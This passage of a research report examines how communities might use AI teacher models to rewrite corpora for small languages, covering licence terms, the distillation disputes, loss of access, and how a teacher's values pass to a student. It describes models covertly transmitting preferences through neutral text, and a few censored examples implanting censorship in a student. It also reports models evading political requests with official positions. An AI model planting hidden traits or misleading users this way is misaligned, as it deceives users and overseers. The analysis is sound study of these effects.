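The agreement does not define "compete". A spelling checker for Irish probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a general assistant in Irish might, since ChatGPT also answers in Irish.

OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them. A community could therefore use GPT to label pages, train a filter on the labels and use it privately. If it published the filter so that speakers elsewhere could use it, the exception would no longer apply, and the community would have to argue that the filter doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells.

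Anthropic's clause is at least as broad. As quoted by ConductAtlas, it forbids customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, contain the same restriction. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product or service, which could be a problem for a community that publishes a corpus written by Claude for others to train on. The customer owns the output, but according to the terms ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic transfers its own rights in the output only if the customer complies with the terms.

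Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service to develop competing models. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally limit preview models to evaluation and testing, and forbid customers to show the output to third parties. Google exempts certain models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its enterprise platform. Without an exemption or written permission, publishing a corpus generated with a preview model would break the rule against showing output to third parties.

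These restrictions also apply to output that never enters the corpus, such as a model's judgment of a reflection or its suggestion for a better prompt. On a strict reading, a developer who uses a closed model only as a judge could still be using it to develop a competitor. The companies may never object to a small research project, but a community that plans to distribute its model widely would be safer with written permission.

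A model provider's terms bind the customer who accepted them. Someone who later downloads a published corpus has usually agreed to nothing with the company whose model wrote it, so they are probably freer to train on it than the community that made it. This does little to help the community, which would normally want to train on the corpus as well as make it.

The community would also carry more of the copyright risk. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI covers certain claims that output infringes somebody's rights, but not if the customer has modified the output or combined it with other companies' products, which would exclude most training corpora.

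The OpenAI agreement normally caps total liability for damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which would be $60,000 for a community that spent that much on rewriting. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, however, and a company could argue that knowingly training a competitor qualifies.

The terms protect communities that guard their texts, as Te Hiku Media does. OpenAI promises not to use business customers' content to improve its services unless they agree, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar it from training models on customers' content. A community can therefore send its archive to either company under these terms without letting the company train on it, though it must still trust the company with the files.

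### What open-weight licences allow

Open-weight models usually come with fewer restrictions, but the differences between them matter.

| Teacher | Publishing a rewritten corpus | Releasing a student trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Depends on the terms; some Google preview output must stay private | Forbidden if the student competes with the company's services |
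| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | Allowed | Allowed, but its name must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Allowed | Allowed, but Google's use restrictions may apply to it |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | Allowed | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Allowed | Allowed |
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) and Apertus (Switzerland) | Allowed | Allowed |

The last three rows cover models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the material and places no conditions on what a model writes. Anyone may therefore rewrite a corpus with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and train a competing model on the result, but OpenAI forbids customers of its closed models from doing the same.

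Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires a developer who trains a model on Llama's output and distributes it to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name and display the words "Built with Llama". This applies even if the developer started from another company's model. Fujii and colleagues, for example, released their data under Meta's licence and used their code dataset to train a Qwen model. Anyone distributing such a model would have to follow the naming rule. The requirement costs nothing, but a community that wanted a model of its own may find it irritating.

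Google claims no rights in text that Gemma 3 generates. But under its terms, a model trained on that text to perform similarly to Gemma counts as a derivative of Gemma, and the developers of such a model must pass Google's use restrictions on to users. A community could argue that it wanted a model that is good at Welsh, not an imitation of Gemma, but it would need a lawyer to tell it whether that argument works.

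Model makers also change their licences between versions. Meta's licence for the original Llama 3 forbade using the model's output to improve other companies' language models. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but with Llama 4 it withheld the usual rights from people and companies based in the European Union. A Latvian company can therefore use Llama 3.3 as a teacher but not Llama 4.

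OLMo 3 and Apertus also come with documentation of their training text, which Fujii and colleagues note is missing for Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3. If a Qwen teacher reproduces a passage from a copyrighted novel, a community can't check it against a list of sources, as it could with a fully open teacher.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's output. Rewriting and annotation are both forms of it. American companies increasingly describe large-scale distillation by their rivals as theft.

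The dispute became prominent in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still getting around its restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Critics replied that American companies had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

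Two of the accused companies already have links to projects for smaller countries or languages. Moonshot makes Kimi K2.5, the judge in the Swiss-led project, and MiniMax built an Arabic model for Saudi Arabia's Humain. If the accusations are right, a community that chooses a Chinese teacher to avoid depending on Anthropic may still end up with a model that has some of Claude's behavior.

A legitimate language project that sends a closed model enough requests could look a lot like a competitor distilling it. SYNTH's requests to Gemini came to only about a two-hundredth of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. But Minder and colleagues had their teacher annotate 51.4 million documents, more than three times the complaint's total, and rewriting a 5-billion-token corpus one page at a time would take about 5 million requests. A project that must use a closed model should probably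 contact the company first and use the model for only a few thousand examples.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Measures to stop this are likely to include stricter identity checks and limits on bulk use, which would also make access harder for honest customers in countries that the model companies know little about.

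So far, the American and Chinese governments have mostly encouraged the release of open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. Its *AI Action Plan*, published in July, called for "leading open models founded on American values". China also promoted open-source AI in an action plan that month. Its 2023 rules already required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Both governments appear to see the spread of their countries' models as a form of influence.

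Either government could change its policy. The 2025 American rule showed how a government might control model weights, and China has included some AI techniques on its list of restricted technology exports since 2020. New controls could stop the next model from leaving the country, but they would do little about copies already on thousands of computers abroad.

### Losing access

A community that uses a closed model can lose access to it partway through a project. OpenAI can suspend a customer if the law requires it or the customer breaks the agreement, or to prevent what it calls a security emergency. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice, but not in every case. Customers may use the service only in supported countries, and OpenAI can change the list. Anthropic can suspend access without being liable for the consequences, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

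Access can depend on a company's ownership as well as its location. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. A language project run by a subsidiary of such a firm would be barred from using Anthropic's models, wherever the subsidiary was based.

AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025* reports that the coding company Windsurf lost nearly all of its direct capacity for some Claude models in June 2025, with less than a week's notice. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Both companies competed with Anthropic, so these cases are weak evidence of how it would treat a university working on Basque, but they do show that a customer may get little warning.

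If the community lost access to the teacher model halfway through rewriting a corpus, it would keep the finished pages and could rewrite the rest with another teacher. The two halves would differ in style and perhaps in judgement, so the community might prefer to start again, which would be affordable for a small corpus.

### New prices and new terms

A supplier can also keep the service running but raise its price. OpenAI can raise its listed prices with fourteen days' notice, and ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic gives thirty. If a closed model costs $60,000 for a 5-billion-token corpus and the price doubles halfway through the job, the bill becomes $90,000. A community can limit this risk by finishing the job within a few weeks, which leaves little time for prices to change.

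Changes to the terms are harder to plan for. OpenAI gives at least thirty days' notice of most changes that materially affect customers, and customers who disagree can leave. Customers with a signed order form generally keep the old terms, but those who ordered through a web page do not. Large companies and governments are more likely to have signed a form, so small organisations tend to get less protection from the same agreement.

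A company can also start enforcing its rules more strictly. AI Hackers reports that in January 2026 Anthropic steered high-volume automated use towards metered pricing or its own coding software. Rewriting a corpus is this kind of use, so a project would be unwise to base its budget on a cheap monthly subscription.

### Depending on the next generation

The risk that would take longest to appear is that nobody releases a better teacher model. A community may rewrite its corpus successfully this year and still need a new model in three years, because its users compare its assistant with the latest commercial ones. It would then depend on a foreign company choosing to publish the weights of a better teacher, and no existing licence requires a company to do so.

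Companies release open weights for their own reasons, such as attracting developers or weakening a competitor, and can stop when those reasons disappear. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had long argued for open release, but in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Any community that had planned around future versions of Meta's Llama models had reason to look for alternatives.

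Switching suppliers solves this problem only while several suppliers still publish good models. The Swiss-led team could choose between American and Chinese teacher models. If only one country's companies kept releasing weights, a community could still choose among those companies' models, but its choice would depend on one government's export policy.

### What a downloaded copy protects

The best reply to these worries is that nobody can take back a model that a community has already downloaded. The community can run Qwen or gpt-oss for as long as it has suitable machines, without paying the maker. The finished corpus is even safer, because the community can train a student model on it without the teacher.

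This deals with most of the first two risks. Suspensions and price rises don't affect a local copy, and a new licence for the next version doesn't change the terms of the old version. The Apache licence is irrevocable, except that users who sue over patents lose the patent rights it grants. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 are slightly less secure, since their makers can end a user's licence for breaking the terms and require the user to delete the model.

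A local copy also makes results easier to check. Anyone can run Minder and colleagues' judge again in five years with the same weights and prompt. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, and OpenAI decides how long that version stays available. A community that wants to compare this year's corpus with a later one should therefore use an open-weight judge, even if a closed model is somewhat better.

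The reply is weaker against governments, which cannot delete the files but can make them harder to use. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned AI imports from China. A student model trained on a Chinese teacher's text could become ineligible for a grant or a public contract, much as Naver became ineligible for South Korea's national contest. The community's most important customer would then reject the model, even if it worked well.

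A downloaded teacher model also stops improving. This does little harm when the task is rewriting old web pages, since a model that writes good Estonian today will still do so in 2030. If the licence allows it, the community can also train its own small model on the best rewrites, as Liang and colleagues did with GPT-4's examples. With a fully open model, engineers can study how it was made and build a successor, but the community would then have to pay for the training it had avoided by using somebody else's model.

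Being able to keep today's open-weight models helps least with languages that current teacher models write badly. If every company stopped publishing models tomorrow, German speakers could keep using the existing ones for years, but Shipibo-Konibo speakers would probably still lack a teacher model good enough to use.

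## Whether a teacher passes its values to the student

A teacher model that writes the language well and has a suitable licence may still pass on its makers' values. It can add their views to a page, or omit or soften what the page said. It can also leave statistical traces in text unrelated to values, such as lists of numbers. All three have occurred in experiments, but for most communities the first two seem to be the larger risk, and speakers of the language can check for them.

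### How models from different countries differ

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) describes a test in which popular models wrote about prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Evaluations of the same people differed between models from different regions, and also within a single model when the language of the prompt changed.

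Much of this bias seems to come from post-training. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study of political bias in recipe translation, cites earlier work that traced geopolitical bias largely to post-training, as well as several studies in which well-known models leaned towards Western opinions. A teacher has nearly always been through post-training, because it has to follow instructions.

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) found no significant link between the region where a model was developed and its ideology on questions about American politics. That may be because a Chinese developer has little reason to shape its model's answers on that subject.

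The models resemble one another more than they resemble people in their broader values. Zhang and colleagues compared their 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, using ten values such as tradition, security and achievement. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. China's DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both came closest to the same group, about a tenth of the respondents, who score high on novelty, power and independence. A community choosing between American and Chinese teachers may therefore have less choice of values than it seems.

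The clearest national difference is in what models refuse to do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests about lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused in English.

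| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama and Qwen) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, so their refusals did not only protect governments from criticism. In a separate comparison using harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was not reliably larger for political requests than for others. The strong evidence is therefore limited to requests set in China and does not show that Chinese models are more cautious about politics in general.

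These figures come partly from models running on their makers' services, which may add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. They also concern requests for help with political action, which a teacher rewriting web pages would rarely receive. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material based on Wikipedia articles, which is closer to the text in a pretraining corpus. Between July and September 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of this material in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. The material DeepSeek refused included articles on freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

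These refusals would matter a great deal for Uyghur, Tibetan or Kazakh, because people use these languages to write about relatives, religion and land on both sides of China's border. Few pages in Latvian or Irish discuss Chinese politics, so the refusals would have little effect there.

### What the teacher writes and what it leaves out

Software can usually recognise a refusal and keep the original page. Evasive answers are harder to spot and would not be included in a count of refusals. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

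DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, often gives the official position instead of refusing. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a standard statement favourable to China and openly refused only 2.7%. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. A teacher's behaviour in English therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour in another language.

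*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such restrictions could spread unnoticed into products built on DeepSeek's open weights. Naseh and colleagues tested whether the restrictions spread to student models. DeepSeek had trained six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. These students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts that R1 censored.

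However, a very small amount of text on a sensitive subject is enough to change this. The team added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. With 10 such answers, the model censored its responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. It also began to censor other subjects related to China. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

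The experiment made five passes over a small dataset, so 30 pages in a corpus of billions of tokens would have much less effect. But it suggests that R1's students turned out so well because their training data probably contained little about China. The number of pages on a subject, and what the teacher did to them, may matter more than the teacher's general reputation.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show that a student can also exaggerate the balance of opinion in its training text. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers, and post-trained three base models on mixtures of those answers, varying each group's share in steps of 10%. On questions the training covered, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data, but when they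 reasoned before answering, the imbalance mostly stayed in proportion to the data. If a teacher gives one side's view on 70% of the pages about a dispute, a student may give it even more often.

Using a model to label text may be safer than using it to write text. When Liu, Yu and colleagues asked the Chinese models only to classify the political requests, three of the four did so readily and almost always correctly. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify most requests about mobilising people in China. A community could reasonably use a Chinese model to find pages on a sensitive subject, then have people or another model rewrite them.

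### Traces in text that looks neutral

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from text that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a Qwen model that it loved wolves and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

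Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned a base model into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about J × d. A student that starts from the same base model and learns to close this gap (measured as squared error) changes its parameters in the direction

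step = Jᵀ × J × d

where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

dᵀ × Jᵀ × J × d = |J × d|²

A square is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher and usually leads towards it, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from another base model, it has a different table, K, and its step is Kᵀ × J × d. There is no general reason for that step to point towards the teacher. The argument covers only small changes and doesn't predict how far the student will move.

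In most experiments, the effect is much weaker between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen through number lists in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for the skill of counting letters. A Qwen model improved after training on a skilled copy's answers to unrelated questions, but an Nvidia Nemotron model trained on the same kind of answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

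Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found some transfer between different models. They varied the training settings across thousands of runs with small base models and counted how many students developed a stronger preference than every student in a control group. The last column gives those students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

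| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and corpora | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

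The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when its prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, and 12.9% without it. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1. It also disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so training all the parameters doesn't always prevent it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises further work that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. A developer could skip those positions in training, but finding them requires a copy of the teacher without the unwanted trait, which a community won't have.

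Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether students pick up their teachers' opinions, using pairs of Llama teachers trained to hold opposite views. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: common-sense puzzles, a general quiz and school mathematics. The team trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers, then gave them an opinion survey. In every combination, the student was closer to its own teacher's side than the opposite teacher's student was. The difference was largest for opinions that divide religious groups, and smallest in the Qwen students.

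This is the most direct evidence that values can pass to a student from another model family through apparently neutral work. The quiz includes some questions on morality and politics, but the school mathematics has none. However, the team had trained its teachers very heavily on opinions, and the result is the difference between two students with opposite teachers. The effect of an ordinary teacher could be much smaller.

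*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students also pick up their teacher's style, reproducing its typical sentence patterns closely enough to help identify the teacher afterwards. In a language with little text, a student could learn a foreign model's sentence patterns as if they were normal grammar.

### When the teacher and the student are related

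Miranda and colleagues advise choosing an untested teacher from the student's own family. A community that follows this advice comes closer to the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest.

Two models with the same brand name may not share a base model, though. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen have different parameters, unless their maker derived one from the other. The table suggests that any traces passed from one to the other would be weak.

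The risk arises when a community downloads a base model as the student and uses the finished assistant made from it as the teacher. The two models differ in the company's post-training, including any political restrictions it added. According to the theoretical argument, even harmless pages from this teacher would pull the student towards the behaviour produced by that post-training.

Avoiding this by using a teacher and student from different model families need not lower quality much. In Miranda and colleagues' tests with a Qwen student, the Qwen teacher scored 1.42 and Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 1.39, averaged over Arabic, German and Indonesian. For a Llama student, the best teacher was a small Gemma model. Liang and colleagues' Arabic project already used different families, with a Qwen teacher and Llama students.

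A community that has to use related models could first test whether the student inherits the teacher's values. *Imprinting* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which a base teacher, a harm-accepting version and a harm-avoiding version all answer the same science questions. The students train only on correct answers, so mistakes cannot pass on the difference between the teachers. The community could replace the two altered versions with the teachers it is considering and give the students a questionnaire about local disputes.

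### Whether a community's constitution overrides the teacher

Writing a constitution and telling the teacher to follow it would probably solve only part of the problem for the community, since Zhang and colleagues found that prompts shift some of a model's values but not others.

Liu, Xu and colleagues told models with a firm political leaning to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. When both rounds of training had favored the same party, Republican-leaning models switched only 2% of their answers and Democratic-leaning models switched 14%. Models that had been neutral throughout switched 58%. However, all these models had learned little except how to answer survey questions, so a good commercial assistant would probably follow instructions much better.

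Minder and colleagues used a constitution to guide a Qwen teacher. Students trained on the teacher's comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, and their priorities correlated strongly with those of leading commercial models. The constitution or the teacher's own values could explain this, but the project used only one teacher and one constitution, so its results cannot show which one does.

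A community could run a small test of whether a teacher's comments follow the written constitution. It would give two teachers from different companies the same 10,000 pages and have each annotate them twice, under two constitutions that disagree about family or land. The written rules are in control if the comments differ mainly by constitution, but not if they differ mainly by teacher. At the speed of Minder and colleagues' teacher, generating the 40,000 comments would take about 10 GPU-hours, or $30. Paying speakers to read 1,000 of them at $1.30 each would cost $1,300.

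People can also write the examples themselves. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did this for a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven scholars and doctoral candidates worked for about a year. They put questions to three models at a time and kept the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably. Common faults were treating a disputed position as settled, claiming neutrality to avoid taking a position, and accepting a question's assumptions about rights or autonomy without examining them. The experts then wrote, edited or approved 2,782 better answers in Arabic and English.

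The team added these to nearly three million ordinary post-training examples for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, so they made up less than 0.2% of the total. On 150 new questions, assessors who didn't know which model was which preferred the new model in 51.3% of judgements and the ordinary one in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both failed. The new model's general abilities stayed about the same. Adding 5,386 pairs of better and worse answers did not clearly improve it further.

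A few thousand good examples can evidently change a model considerably, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The three assessors had led the writing of the framework. All three preferred the new model overall, but they agreed on individual questions only slightly more than chance. The new model's answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the other model's, and longer answers won more often. Some of the extra length was intended, because the framework asks for context.

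One of the three teams wrote or edited nearly all its answers, and the new model won 80% of judgements on that team's questions. Another team took almost half its answers unchanged from existing models, and the new model won only 33% of judgements on its questions. This is weak evidence that hand-written answers work better, because the teams also covered different subjects.

Sencar and colleagues worked in post-training and did not apply their framework to a teacher that alters a corpus. A community could combine the approaches by training the teacher on a few thousand of its own examples before it annotates anything. Those examples might change leanings that a written rule does not, and the community could reuse them in the student's post-training.

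### Mixing teachers, checking pages and keeping the originals

Using several teachers helps where their leanings differ. Two teachers could each rewrite the same pages, and speakers of the language could then read only those where the versions differ in substance. With the small, fast teacher priced earlier, a second version of a 5-billion-token corpus would cost another $450. Comparing the versions would reveal many national differences, such as a missing paragraph about a protest, but not the preferences that American and Chinese models share.

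Mixing the two teachers' output without comparing it is less useful. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that further training on example answers with an even balance of opinions could bring a one-sided model back to the middle. When the training used pairs of better and worse answers instead, the model mostly kept its earlier leaning. Balancing the output also requires knowing which way each teacher leans on each question, and people in Riga may not hold the view midway between Washington's and Beijing's.

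Speakers who review a sample need to see the original beside the new version, because they can't spot an omission from the rewritten page alone. A random sample also won't catch problems with rare subjects. If a subject appears on one page in a thousand, a corpus of 5 million pages contains 5,000 pages about it, but a sample of 1,000 pages will include about one. It would be better to search for the subjects most likely to cause trouble and take 300 pages on each. At $1.30 per page, reading both versions would cost $780 per subject.

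Keeping the originals in the training mix gives the student another source for what the teacher left out, and it also seems to help with alignment. In a smaller experiment by Minder and colleagues, a student trained on the reflections but not on the harmful documents themselves followed the constitution little better than a student without reflections. The originals are useful because they cover the same subjects as the rewritten pages. When Liu, Xu and colleagues instead diluted a one-sided set of opinions with unrelated tasks, their models still exaggerated the imbalance.

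### The web was never neutral

Unaltered web text also carries foreign values. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matches web data against 118 million articles from state media. In several languages with little text, state media account for a substantial share of all web data, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite research in which exposure to such content made models more favourable to the leaders and institutions it promotes.

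*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the Latvian company Tilde blocks websites that spread Russian state propaganda in any language, and also filters Russian-language pages by subject. For example, Russian law punishes many public statements about gay and transgender people, so Russian pages on the subject mostly reflect the state's view. A model trained on them would learn what people could safely publish, which may differ from what they think.

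A teacher has an advantage over the web because a community can audit the teacher. If the community keeps the original pages, the constitution and a copy of the teacher's weights, it can rewrite any page again and see what changed. It can't ask the millions of anonymous people who wrote the web's pages why they wrote what they did. Rewriting may also remove some prejudice, as the Hindi measurements of caste bias suggested.

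Auditing a teacher by questioning it about its opinions is not enough to predict what its students will learn. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how each teacher's own training documents had expressed the preference.

Choosing a teacher model is hardest for a language like Uyghur. Its web text contains a lot of state media, Chinese models are likely to avoid subjects that matter to many of its speakers, and American models may write Uyghur badly. A few thousand pages by trusted authors may help more than any amount of rewriting by a model.

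### Who speaks for the community

The phrase "the community's values" can hide a great deal of disagreement among the community's members. In the village with the poisoned dogs, for example, the farmers, the dog owners and the council would each write a different constitution.

The framework from Sencar and colleagues reflects the judgement of trained scholars, and they say it does not represent the range of opinion among Muslims. Under the framework, the model should present recognised disagreements among scholars, but they dropped a few questions on which the reviewers could not agree. A different group of seven experts might have written different answers.

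A survey would include more people, but if the training examples follow the majority on every question, a view held by 40% of speakers still disappears. Including that view in proportion to its support is better, although the amplification that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured suggests that the student may still underrepresent it. The examples should describe the disagreement and identify who holds each view.

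Filtering raises the same problem. Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and a filter aimed at the Russian state could also remove pages where its members discuss their own lives. Members of this minority should have a say in how the filter works.

Whoever pays for the work or runs the computer will often decide what the constitution says, unless the project sets another procedure first. The project could publish the constitution in the community's language, name its authors, invite objections before training and record the ones it rejects. Elders, teachers, religious leaders, young people and speakers abroad might review different parts.

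If two groups still cannot agree on a constitution, computing costs are low enough that each could have its own model. At the prices worked out earlier, annotating a small corpus under a second constitution and training a second model on it would add less than $1,000. The groups would still have to decide which model the schools and public offices use.
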